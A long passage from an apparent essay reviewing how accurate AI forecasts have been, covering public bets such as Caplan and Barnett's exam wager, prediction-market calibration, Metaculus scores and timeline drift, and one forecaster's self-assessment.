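A panel that both men accept will judge the bet, which may take months, so the result might not come until well into 2028. The judges will decide whether each task was feasible by the deadline with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, even if nobody attempted it. This is fair to Brundage, since companies have no commercial reason to try some of the tasks, but the judges may have to guess whether an untried task would have succeeded. The mathematics task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs. After the mathematician Daniel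 Litt raised concerns, the two men narrowed it to converting the proofs in 20 papers into a form that a computer can check, and all 20 conversions must succeed.

In September, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". This is weak evidence, because he stands to win the bet and gave no task-by-task grades. Two months later, AI had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The panel would have to decide whether a proof counts as a Nobel-caliber scientific discovery, and how much of the work people did.

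### Five exams out of six

ChatGPT got a D on a labor economics midterm set by Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University. Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, put the share of new technologies that grossly overpromise at 95% or more, and in January 2023 he accepted a bet from Matthew Barnett, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI. By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett selects. If it gets at least an A- on five of them, with one attempt each, Caplan owes Barnett $500. Otherwise Barnett owes Caplan $500, which he paid in advance. (The terms don't spell out whether a winning Barnett also gets his own $500 back, but he would have nothing to gain otherwise.)

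Caplan grades the exams himself. Barnett can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can throw out a flawed or unfairly graded exam and replace it with an older one.

Three months after the bet, GPT-4 took the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed. It scored 73 out of 100, an A, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Caplan had expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He first suspected that his blog post about the exam had entered the training data, though friends assured him that it had not. A new exam from the fall of 2023 was a better check, and GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90 on it (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

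In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted that base rates had failed him. He did not concede the bet, because he still gave himself a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck, and he noted that inflation was reducing the real value of what he would have to repay. The terms don't require a bettor who expects to lose to pay early. His grading was still more convincing than most of the self-grading in earlier sections, because the grade he gave counted against his own bet.

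Barnett writes in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan had won 24 bets in a row before this one. If each bet had been an even chance, a streak that long would happen by luck about once in 17 million tries, so Caplan is clearly good at choosing bets and opponents. But the streak didn't show that he could judge AI. One reader of his original post had objected that a forecaster who always applies the base rate for new technologies will be right 95% of the time but will miss every transformative one until it is obvious.

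### A victory claimed too early

In June 2022, Scott Alexander bet a commenter named Vitor $100 that image generators would learn to combine the parts of a scene as instructed. The best model at the time, DALL-E 2, put the lipstick on the astronaut when the prompt asked for it on the fox. Alexander guessed that such problems would go away with "a few months of future research". Vitor thought that solving them might require something close to human-level intelligence.

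They agreed on five prompts. One described a library scene in stained glass, in which a woman has a raven perched on her shoulder and the bird holds a key in its mouth. On June 1, 2025, the best model would get ten tries at each prompt. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one try matched every detail. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern Branwen would decide.

Three months later Alexander declared victory in the Astral Codex Ten post *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He thought Google's Imagen model had got the cat, llama and basketball prompts right. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI had his professional evaluators check the images. They accepted only the cat, because the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander retracted his claim, apologised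 to Vitor and added the episode to the public list of mistakes on his blog.

The next test came in January 2024, and forecasters had the preceding year to predict whether Chen would declare the bet won. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a 90% community forecast that one would. Chen's evaluators judged that DALL-E 3 got two of the five prompts right, one fewer than it needed, and the question resolved as no. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen still expected an AI to win by 2025, but doubted how well the five prompts measured image understanding.

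Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes how the bet ended. Alexander thought a newer Imagen model had managed three out of five by December 2024, but he couldn't reach Chen to confirm it, so he let the bet continue. On June 1, 2025, ChatGPT got all five. Branwen agreed that Alexander had won and accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint. Alexander was right about the outcome, but even by his own grading, the "few months" took about two and a half years.

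In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won on the agreed terms but denied that this showed AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build wholes out of their parts. Alexander reported that ChatGPT still failed a harder prompt, which combined lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper, a raven and a key in one picture. The bet's five prompts were a reasonable test of compositionality in 2022, but by the time models could handle them, both sides were arguing about harder ones.

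### Twenty-seven years

In the first bet on Long Bets, *Bet 1* (2002), software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The $20,000 stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass as human in a text conversation. The rules in KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) are much stricter than those of most versions. Three judges each interview four candidates, the computer and three people, for two hours per candidate. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the people.

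The ranking rule could lead to a dispute. At most two of the four candidates can fail it, so a machine that nobody could tell from a person would fail by chance in up to half of all trials. The rules require at least three trials in a session but do not specify how many the computer must pass, and the test would be far easier if it had to pass one instead of three. A committee made up of one member from each side and a third whom those two choose will have to settle this.

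The bet remains open, despite several announcements that a machine has passed the Turing test. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman made headlines for supposedly passing, but Kurzweil rejected the claim, even though accepting it would have helped him win. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he expected a long period of dubious claims. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, reported that two language models had convinced people they were human, but this does not settle the bet, which requires a session under its own rules. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes continuing disagreement over whether language models have passed and whether passing would show intelligence. Forecasters on a Metaculus question about the bet, opened by Barnett (2020), have put the chance that a computer will pass in time at 85%.

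### What waiting costs

Long Bets accepts only even odds, so a bet there can show only which side of 50% each person is on. It also takes the stakes in advance, invests them, and gives half of the growth to the foundation that runs the site. Kaufman (2019), in *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, worked out what this costs. Suppose a dollar grows to $g$ dollars over the life of the bet. A bettor who invests it for charity instead ends up with $g$. A bettor who wins has two original dollars plus half the growth on both, or $g+1$. The bet is worth making, as a way of raising money for charity, only if the chance of winning is at least

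$$\frac{g}{g+1}$$

With 7% returns, a bettor needs to be 60% confident to justify a six-year bet and 90% confident for one of about 32 years. Kapor and Kurzweil's 27-year bet would require 86% confidence, and they can't both have been right to be that confident. With 3% returns, it would require 69%. A commenter cited Branwen's finding that Long Bets invests more conservatively than Kaufman had assumed.

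The programmer who wrote the original Long Bets software replied that almost nobody uses the site to maximise donations. People bet there to take a position in public. That's probably true of most of the bets in this section, so the stakes are weaker evidence of how confident the bettors are.

The table shows the chance of success at which the side betting on AI breaks even, ignoring interest.

| Bet | Agreed | Deadline | Break-even chance | State in December 2026 |
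|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapor and Kurzweil | 2002 | End of 2029 | 50% | Open after 24 years |
| Alexander and Vitor | June 2022 | June 2025 | 50% | AI side won on the final day |
| Caplan and Barnett | January 2023 | January 2029 | 50% | First A after three months; Caplan did not concede |
| Marcus and Brundage | December 2024 | End of 2027 | 91% | Open |

All four bets are on whether AI will do something by a date, so a bet can end before its deadline only if the optimist wins. Counting the bets settled so far will therefore overstate how often optimists win. The surveys have a similar bias, because milestones reached early can be graded before those reached late.

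### Offers to bet against short timelines

Barnett has taken both sides in public bets on AI progress. In 2022, before his bet with Caplan, he and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They listed feats they doubted AI would achieve soon, including scoring above 80% on every subject in MMLU, emptying a dishwasher at close to human speed without breaking anything, and driving a Tesla with fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. Because incentives weaken over long periods, they also offered to split the bet into repeated two-year contracts.

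At least one reader accepted an even-odds version ending in 2026. After Google's Minerva result on MATH that summer, Barnett put his chance of winning that bet at about 50%. He had trusted other people's descriptions of MATH as difficult, but found the problems fairly easy when he finally downloaded them. The next year he wrote that he would very probably lose. Three years after the offer, AI had met the benchmark and mathematics conditions, but not the dishwasher and driving ones.

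Some readers thought the offer was unfair to people who feared AI, since they could not spend their winnings if AI killed them. A sceptic can address this by paying first and collecting later if the world survives, but must then trust the other side to repay years afterwards.

Benjamin Moll, an economist, had more success in August 2026. He proposed a bet on X, and within two days he and Andrew Ho had staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. The question is whether US real GDP per person will rise at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) anticipate most of the problems that troubled earlier bets:

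- Growth counts from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession can't win the bet.
- Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.
- If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will use the government's third estimate for that quarter.
- The payments rise with consumer prices, and both sides keep their money until the end, so nobody loses investment income.

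The odds imply a 20% chance of explosive growth. To make this bet on Long Bets, MacAskill's side would have had to believe that the chance was above 50%. But the bet is less secure than one on Long Bets, because no money is held in escrow and the winners must rely on the losers' honor for more than seven years.

Badly chosen thresholds can make a bet nearly useless. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, one side bet $5,000 against the other's $25,000 that the AI market would crash by the end of 2026, which implies a chance of about 17%. A crash requires two of three things: annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI, annual revenue below $400 million at Anthropic, or quarterly data center revenue below $8.5 billion at Nvidia. Both AI companies' revenues have grown far past these thresholds, so the crash side has in effect lost, and would have even if share prices had halved.

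The writer Freddie deBoer has offered to bet that AI will not upend the economy by February 14, 2029. He wins only if every one of his conditions holds, including that no occupational category in the official statistics loses half its jobs. In *AI and the Economy*, Kling points out that some tiny category might shrink that much even if AI does not upend the economy, and gives deBoer about a 60% chance of winning.

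Many offers to bet on AI progress find no taker. A commenter on *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* offers to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. *2025 in AI predictions* records that the programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his own company's system would be AGI by the end of 2025, as judged by skill at proving theorems. The prediction failed, but he lost no money if nobody took the bet.

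Even Long Bets does not record when predictors refuse a bet. A commenter on Kaufman's post complained that a prediction can stay on the site, with no note, after its author has declined a challenger. Another commenter quoted Branwen's count of the site's expired predictions on all subjects, in which false predictions outnumbered true ones by more than three to one. People willing to bet at even odds should be right at least half the time, so these predictors were badly overconfident.

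The largest refused offers were made to Elon Musk. *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) challenged his views on the future of AI. In April 2024, Marcus offered to bet $1 million against Musk's guess that smarter-than-human AI would arrive in 2025. Marcus added in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that an investor had offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk did not respond. In August 2026, he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus offered to bet another $1 million, and Musk again did not reply.

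## Prediction markets and forecasting platforms

Musk could ignore Marcus's offers because a bet needs two willing people. In a prediction market, anyone who thinks the current probability is wrong can trade against it, and the trade moves the price. Forecasting platforms get a similar running estimate by pooling volunteers' forecasts. Both record dated probabilities that analysts can check once the questions resolve.

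### From trades to a probability

Kalshi, an exchange regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to gain 8 cents by buying at 62 cents, and their buying pushes the price up. If the price settles at 62 cents, news reports usually call that a 62% chance. Manifold works much the same way with play money.

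People who stake more money in a prediction market have more influence on the price, so the price isn't quite the average opinion. Metaculus avoids this by not using money. Its "community prediction" is a median of forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. It also calculates a "Metaculus prediction", which gives more weight to forecasters with good records and pushes the result away from 50% to correct for known human biases.

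An analyst draws a calibration curve by recording each question's probability at a chosen moment, grouping similar probabilities into bins, and plotting the share of each bin that resolved yes. A calibrated market's points lie on the diagonal. *Are prediction markets accurate?* plots this curve for more than 7,600 resolved Polymarket predictions, but most of the middle bins hold fewer than 50 markets. With 50 markets priced near 50%, luck alone can easily move a point by 14 percentage points in either direction. The curve is most reliable below 5% and above 95%, where being right often takes little skill.

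Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, summarised the curve in a slope instead. He used data from 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts to fit the equation

$$\text{logit}(\text{chance of yes}) = a + b \times \text{logit}(\text{price})$$

where logit($x$) is the logarithm of $x/(1-x)$. If $a$ is close to zero, a slope $b$ of 1 means that prices are calibrated, a slope above 1 means that they are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. For political contracts on Kalshi a week before closing, the slope was 1.83, so a price of 70 cents meant roughly an 83% chance. Weather contracts erred the other way. At 75 cents, they paid out only about 69% of the time.

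Prices for distant events were generally too close to 50%. Among trades made more than a month ahead, five of Le's six topics had slopes above 1, and the average slope across all his groups of trades was 1.32. At that slope, a 10-cent contract would have about a 5% chance of paying out. AI contracts may behave the same way, but AI isn't one of the six topics.

### Metaculus on AI

The best measurements for AI questions come from Metaculus, though analysts have disagreed about how good they are. The table shows the community prediction's scores on yes-or-no questions.

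| Analysis | AI questions | Brier score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* (2021) | 41 | 0.203 | 0.203 expected if perfectly calibrated |
| *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (March 2023) | 33 | 0.230 | 0.151 for 1,374 questions on all topics |
| Metaculus (May 2023) | 64 | 0.207 | 0.25 for always saying 50% |

*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* also quotes Metaculus's own track record page, which at the time showed scores of 0.237 for AI and 0.126 for all topics. Its author concluded that the community performed close to randomly on AI. Metaculus (2023) replied that the 0.237 covered only a small subset of its AI questions, and that the score across all 64, with 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, was 0.207.

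Metaculus's staff added that even a perfect forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on any question whose true probability is between 30% and 70%. When they ran a simulation in which the community's forecasts were perfectly calibrated, its score on the 64 questions was still worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The record is therefore consistent with good calibration, but 64 questions may be too few to rule out fairly bad calibration.

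The community's 0.207 is better than chance, as Metaculus says, but saying 50% every time is an easy baseline to beat because most of the events people ask about don't happen. In the 2021 analysis, 11 of the 41 events happened, so someone who said 27% every time would have scored 0.196, slightly better than the community. In the March 2023 analysis, someone who always gave the overall frequency would have scored 0.232, about the same as the community's 0.230. This test is somewhat unfair, because nobody knew those frequencies in advance. Still, the community seems to have been poor at telling which AI events were likelier than others. The Metaculus prediction did better, with 0.182 on the 64 questions.

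The results for quantities look stronger. For these, Metaculus uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the result will be at most $x$, and the question's range is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then

$$\text{CRPS} = \int_0^1 \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{\text{result} \le x\}\right)^2 dx$$

Forecasts of a numeric result can be scored by averaging the Brier scores for every yes-or-no question of the form "will the result be at most $x$?" On 88 AI questions the community scored 0.096, better than the 0.172 that a forecaster would have scored by treating every value in the range as equally likely. That baseline is easy to beat because it ignores the current value. A trend line would have been a better test.

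The Metaculus prediction did slightly worse than the community on questions about quantities (0.103). A staff member explained in a comment that the community had been overconfident on its worst AI questions, and that pushing the forecasts further from the middle made this worse.

### Too many events, too little progress on benchmarks

Charles Dillon, who wrote the 2021 analysis, also looked for directional bias. The community's probabilities implied that about 17.5 of the 41 developments would happen, and 11 did. If the questions were independent, there was a 2.5% chance that so few would happen. They weren't fully independent, so the evidence is weaker than that, but it suggests forecasters expected too many of the developments to happen.

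Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined forecasts on 111 questions that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, 69 of which had resolved clearly by June 2023. The forecasts had no overall bias, but forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. When they overestimated, the true value was more often below their 10th percentile than between their 10th and 50th, so these misses tended to be large.

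Prieto doubts that some of the questions were good measures of AI progress. Several were about the world's top supercomputers, many of which mostly run numerical simulations. Counts of new papers over six months may depend on conference deadlines. Excluding these questions would leave mainly those about benchmarks, where the community underestimated progress.

Prieto also found that the tournament's forecasts had an average log score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions about quantities on the site (higher is better). Peter Mühlbacher of Metaculus objected that the comparison was a bit unfair because many of the AI questions had closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual for the site.

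All of these scores are more than three years old. The newer studies are much larger, but they don't isolate AI. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026) examines 6,797 Kalshi and Polymarket markets that its author considered potentially useful. Their combined accuracy improved until early 2025 but has not improved since. The author used to be Metaculus's chief technology officer and now runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, so he has a commercial reason to find fault with the markets.

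### The date that keeps moving

Anthony (2020) opened the Metaculus question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in January 2020, and it has since drawn about 1,700 forecasters. A companion question about general AI opened that August. Neither has a probability to grade yet, but their median forecasts show how the community's view has changed.

| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
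|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2051 | About 2070 |
| 2022 | – | Mid-2057 |
| 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | – |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The largest change came between 2022 and 2023. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved about 26 years earlier in a single year. The thirteen-year shift in the researcher survey came at about the same time.

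Critics often take a long drift like this as proof of bad forecasting, since a calibrated forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable. The exact rule is narrower. If $p_t$ is a calibrated forecaster's probability today that something will happen by a fixed date, then

$$p_t = E[p_{t+1}]$$

meaning that today's probability must equal the average of what the forecaster expects to say later. Someone who says 10% may expect to say 9% next month in most cases, as long as there is a small chance of saying much more. So a steady drift can be perfectly rational, and the rule applies to probabilities, not to median dates.

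The rule does limit how often large changes can happen. If the forecasters of August 2020, who thought general AI was 50 years away, had given every year the same chance, they would have put the chance of its arrival by November 2030 at about 13%. By July 2026, the community put it at 50%. A calibrated forecast that starts at 13% can rise to 50% at most about a quarter of the time. Half of those cases would come true, so if they were more common, the event would happen more than 13% of the time. A calibrated community could therefore have changed its forecast this much, but it would have had to be somewhat unlucky. If the 2020 forecasters had given the first decade only 5%, the limit would be one in ten.

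The forecasts also moved in both directions. The forecast date for general AI went from April 2030 to June 2033 during 2025, then back to late 2030 by July 2026. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares the dates individual researchers gave. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025, nearly all moved them later or left them unchanged during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. Anyone who had extended the trend in early 2025 would have been wrong about the next update.

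The forecast for weakly general AI shows a different pattern, with the median date staying two years away. In a December 2024 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the median was 11 December 2026. Ten months later, it was 17 October 2027. A calibrated forecaster's median would also stay two years away if the event had a constant 29% chance each year until it happened. But AI improved a lot during those ten months, so a constant yearly chance is hard to defend unless the forecasters thought the remaining obstacle wasn't capability.

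### An obsolete test

AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, but a year later the median forecast for weakly general AI was still more than a year away. The criteria may be the reason. A single system must pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest that no longer runs. It must also interpret ambiguous pronouns, explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after limited practice, and do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers. Companies train their models on much of the internet, so almost none could show that they meet the last condition.

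The general AI question has broader criteria, including robotic skills and a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose the machine. Sarma and colleagues note that its forecast date has moved much closer despite the robotics condition. A forecaster who expects AI to transform office work soon could still give a late date because robots are clumsy.

The forecasts for these two questions also don't fit with the forecast for a third. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected superintelligence 32.8 months after weakly general AI. Adding that to the October 2027 median gives July 2030, three years before the median for general AI. Only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question, so the mismatch may come partly from different people answering each question. But a commenter on *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* points out that medians don't have to add up even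 if the same people answer every question and each person's answers are consistent.

Manifold has a copy of the general AI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, with the same criteria. In April 2026 it had only 23 traders and an expected date of 2036. This isn't directly comparable with Metaculus's 2033, because an expected date is an average, and a few traders who think AGI will take until 2100 can pull it later.

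### Which company has the top model?

The monthly markets on which company will have the best AI model are the best candidates for a record that resolves quickly. Polymarket settles its version using scores from Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Under the rules in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, the company with the highest score at noon Eastern time on the last day of the month wins. If two companies tie, the one whose name comes first alphabetically wins, so Google would beat xAI.

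Those rules use the leaderboard with "style control" off. Style control adjusts for features such as length and formatting, which can win an answer votes without making it better. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* was nearly the same market but used the leaderboard with style control on, so the two could have different winners in the same month.

Asterisk reports that experts don't consider Arena a credible measure because it relies on votes instead of performance on tasks. The article also criticises Kalshi's weekly market on the Arena leaderboard for covering too short a period to inform a real decision. Both criticisms are about the market's usefulness, not its calibration, since a market can give well-calibrated forecasts of a flawed leaderboard.

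On 3 January 2025, traders gave Google's Gemini an 83% chance of leading at the end of that month and ChatGPT a 13% chance, according to Mousterou (2025). In mid-May 2026, Polymarket's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* had Anthropic at 70%, Google at 21% and OpenAI at 7%.

These markets need careful scoring because each company has its own contract and only one can win. If Anthropic won the June market, the average Brier score for the ten largest companies listed would be about 0.014 at the mid-May prices. If Google won, the favorite would have lost, but the average would still be about 0.11, far better than Metaculus's 0.207. The average stays low because seven of the ten companies had almost no chance, and giving them about 1% each earns a near-perfect score on their contracts. It is fairer to count each month as one forecast and check how often the favorite wins.

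Monthly markets resolve barely often enough for that test. Suppose the favorite's price averages 75% over 24 months. If the market were calibrated, the favorite would win 18 times on average, and 14 or fewer times in about 5% of cases. If favorites really won only 60% of the time, the test would detect the overconfidence about half the time. Weekly markets resolve four times as often but don't provide four times the evidence, because the same company often leads for weeks. Neither Le nor Asterisk reports results for the top-model markets separately, so the test remains to be done. It would also need a baseline, and predicting that the current leader stays ahead would be hard to beat.

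Inside information, a problem in Steinhardt's contest too, could also flatter the score. In 2026 OpenAI fired an employee for trading on prediction markets.

### Where the money goes

By mid-May, people had traded $5.9 million in the June market, but only 29% of that was in contracts on the three companies with a realistic chance. The xAI contract, priced at about 1%, had over $1 million in trades, more than Anthropic's. Some of that trading may date from when xAI's chances looked better, and some may come from traders betting against it for a small, nearly certain profit. A market's total volume is therefore a poor guide to how much thought went into the leading prices.

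Higher trading volume also doesn't reliably go with better accuracy. Asterisk found that it did so only in markets that lasted at least 90 days. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* found that the largest markets on Manifold were no more accurate than smaller ones, and were less accurate in their early and middle stages.

Traders could exploit many errors on Kalshi. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a startup founder whose AI turned $35 into $2 million there in seven months, mostly by finding mispriced markets faster than people could. He doubts that it could repeat this, because it has already taken most of the easy money. Some traders also profit from loosely worded questions by betting on what the rules literally require while others bet on the obvious meaning.

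Long markets, like Long Bets, cost people investment income. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening within four years and savings earn 4% a year. Betting against it at a price of 10 cents means paying 90 cents now for a 95% chance of $1 in four years. That is worth only 81 cents today, so nobody should make the bet. The price has to rise above

$$1 - \frac{0.95}{1.04^4} \approx 0.19$$

before it pays to push it down again. A price of 15 cents could therefore stay there for years although every trader believes 5%. This would produce the compression that Le found in distant markets, though he doesn't test for causes. It may also help explain why Manifold's probabilities were about 8 points too high early in a market's life and only 1 point too high near the end.

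Platforms can reduce the problem by paying interest on stakes. Manifold lends users back some of the play money they have tied up. *Manifold Markets isn't very good* mentions this as a possible argument for Manifold's calibration over longer periods. Metaculus ties up no money, but it has barely any long-range record. In March 2023 it had only eight resolved questions, on any topic, with forecasts made five years ahead.

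### When "yes" closes the question early

A question such as "Will AI do X by 31 December?" can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Suppose an analyst samples each price 30 days before the question resolves, as Asterisk did alongside samples at 7 and 90 days. If X doesn't happen by the deadline, the sample comes from 1 December. If X happens in June, the sample comes from May. Every price sampled before December therefore belongs to a question that resolved yes, so the market will look far too cautious at those prices even if it was perfectly calibrated. Elections avoid this bias because they have fixed dates, which many AI questions lack. An analyst can avoid it by choosing the sampling dates when the questions open.

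Dillon ran into the same problem with Metaculus questions that asked for a date. Seven of the 41 had resolved, six of them earlier than the median forecast and five before the 25th percentile. As with the survey milestones, this leaves out slower events, whose questions were still open.

*An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions* therefore compares all 41 with what the forecasters had expected by then:

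| Chance given to resolving by then | Questions | Resolved |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |
| 50% to 75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25% to 50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

The forecasts implied about six resolutions at the bottom of each range and about eleven at the middle. Seven questions resolved, so the date questions give no sign that AI was progressing faster than forecast. Commenters on one overdue question in the top group argue that it should already have resolved, and counting it would bring the total to eight.

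## The errors that recur across the records

Metaculus's forecasters overestimated how many AI events would happen and underestimated progress on benchmarks, and most of the other records show much the same pattern. Whether the field expects too much or too little of AI therefore depends on which questions are counted. The table groups the errors by subject.

| Subject | Usual error | Records that show it | Records that don't |
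|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | Too low | Steinhardt's contest, far too low on MATH and MMLU; the 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave three benchmark results 7% to 20%; the Metaculus questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned; LEAP, where AI passed the median 2030 figure for FrontierMath in 2026 | The 2025 AI Digest survey, almost exact on two of five and seven points too high on a third; *AI 2027*, about ten points too high on SWE-bench Verified |
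| Dates for tasks | Mixed | The 2022 researchers, too late on every task settled by 2023; researchers in several surveys, decades too late on mathematics | The 2016 researchers, whom Alexander judged "just right" overall |
| Company revenue | Too low | AI Digest entrants, with $16 billion against $30.4 billion; LEAP's superforecasters, whose figure for December 2026 the companies passed by July; *AI 2027*, slightly low for 2025 | Todd's own forecast for 2026, possibly too high |
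| Deals, regulation and public concern | Too early or too high | The *State of AI Report*, 38% on investment and on geopolitics with half credit; AI Digest entrants, who expected three times the public concern that Gallup found | The *State of AI Report* on policy, 67%; its forecast on humanoid robots, where funding rose instead of falling |
| Robots and vehicles | Too early | Car and technology executives, with none of 18 overdue predictions right; Radical Ventures, whose robotaxi forecast held in three cities of five | Brooks, who put driverless taxis no earlier than 2032 |
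| Ranges | Too narrow | Metaculus, with 2 of 16 outcomes in the middle half of the forecast; Steinhardt's contest, with two of four outside 90% ranges | The 2025 AI Digest survey, where 77% of the 80% ranges held |

The most consistent error is forecasting too little revenue. Even *AI 2027*, one of the fastest published scenarios, put its largest company at $38 billion in annualized revenue in September 2026, when by Todd's figures Anthropic had about $65 billion. But nearly all of these forecasts concern OpenAI and Anthropic, so the errors in this row are closer to one large surprise than to several separate ones.

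Sceptics have been wrong about revenue too. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu reviewed a November 2024 talk in which Zitron, a widely cited critic of the industry, called Meta a dying company and said the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow. Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026, and revenue at Google's parent company rose 15% and 23%. Both companies earn most of their money from advertising, so their growth is weaker evidence about AI than the revenue of AI companies.

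The errors in the row on robots and vehicles are consistent, but most were made by people selling the products. Forecasting panels have few graded questions on robots, and LEAP's main one, on the share of US ride-hailing trips taken in self-driving vehicles, runs to 2030. Deals and regulation are the least consistent group, with a handful of questions in each record and results in both directions.

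### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd, who writes about AI and forecasts on the LEAP panel, compared the forecasts of superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and himself over the previous 18 months. He has answered LEAP's questions since August 2025, so he could compare his forecasts with those of the panel's three groups. Company leaders make predictions in speeches and interviews, without agreed wording or resolution rules. Todd also included *AI 2027* and the December 2024 edition of the survey of conference authors.

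Todd compares each forecast with the outcome, or with the latest figure if the deadline is still ahead. For his own forecasts he also checks whether the figure falls inside the range he gave. He made five, which he calls rushed:

- **FrontierMath.** He forecast 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- **LiveCodeBench Pro.** He forecast 23% by the end of 2026. He gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute reported 33% for GPT-5.2. Either figure beats his forecast, which was well above the average of every group.
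- **METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate.** He forecast six hours by the end of 2026, with a range of roughly five to nine, and judged in October that this was on track. Most people expected three hours, a level that AI reached in the spring.
- **Work tasks done with AI assistance.** Most forecasters expected 4% by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%, which was inside his range.
- **Revenue of the leading AI companies.** He forecast $225 billion by the end of 2026, which may be too high, though he expects the result to fall inside his range.

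Three of the five are inside his ranges. LEAP usually collects 25th and 75th percentiles, and if his ranges are of that kind, a calibrated forecaster would expect two or three. The two misses are more informative because both forecasts were far too low.

Todd grades one of his older essays more loosely. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and listed what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if trends continued. He now counts about three of those predictions as on track and three or four as too slow. Many readers had accused him of uncritically accepting company hype in the essay.

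Todd did worst on mathematics, as nearly everyone did. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Todd counts one of those problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as solved by AI in September 2026. He had put the chance of such a result by December 2027 at 7%, which gives him a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to predict it, in July 2025, and Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

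Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were the only group he found mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. He suggests that when a leader predicts something within six months, it should be expected in six to 18.

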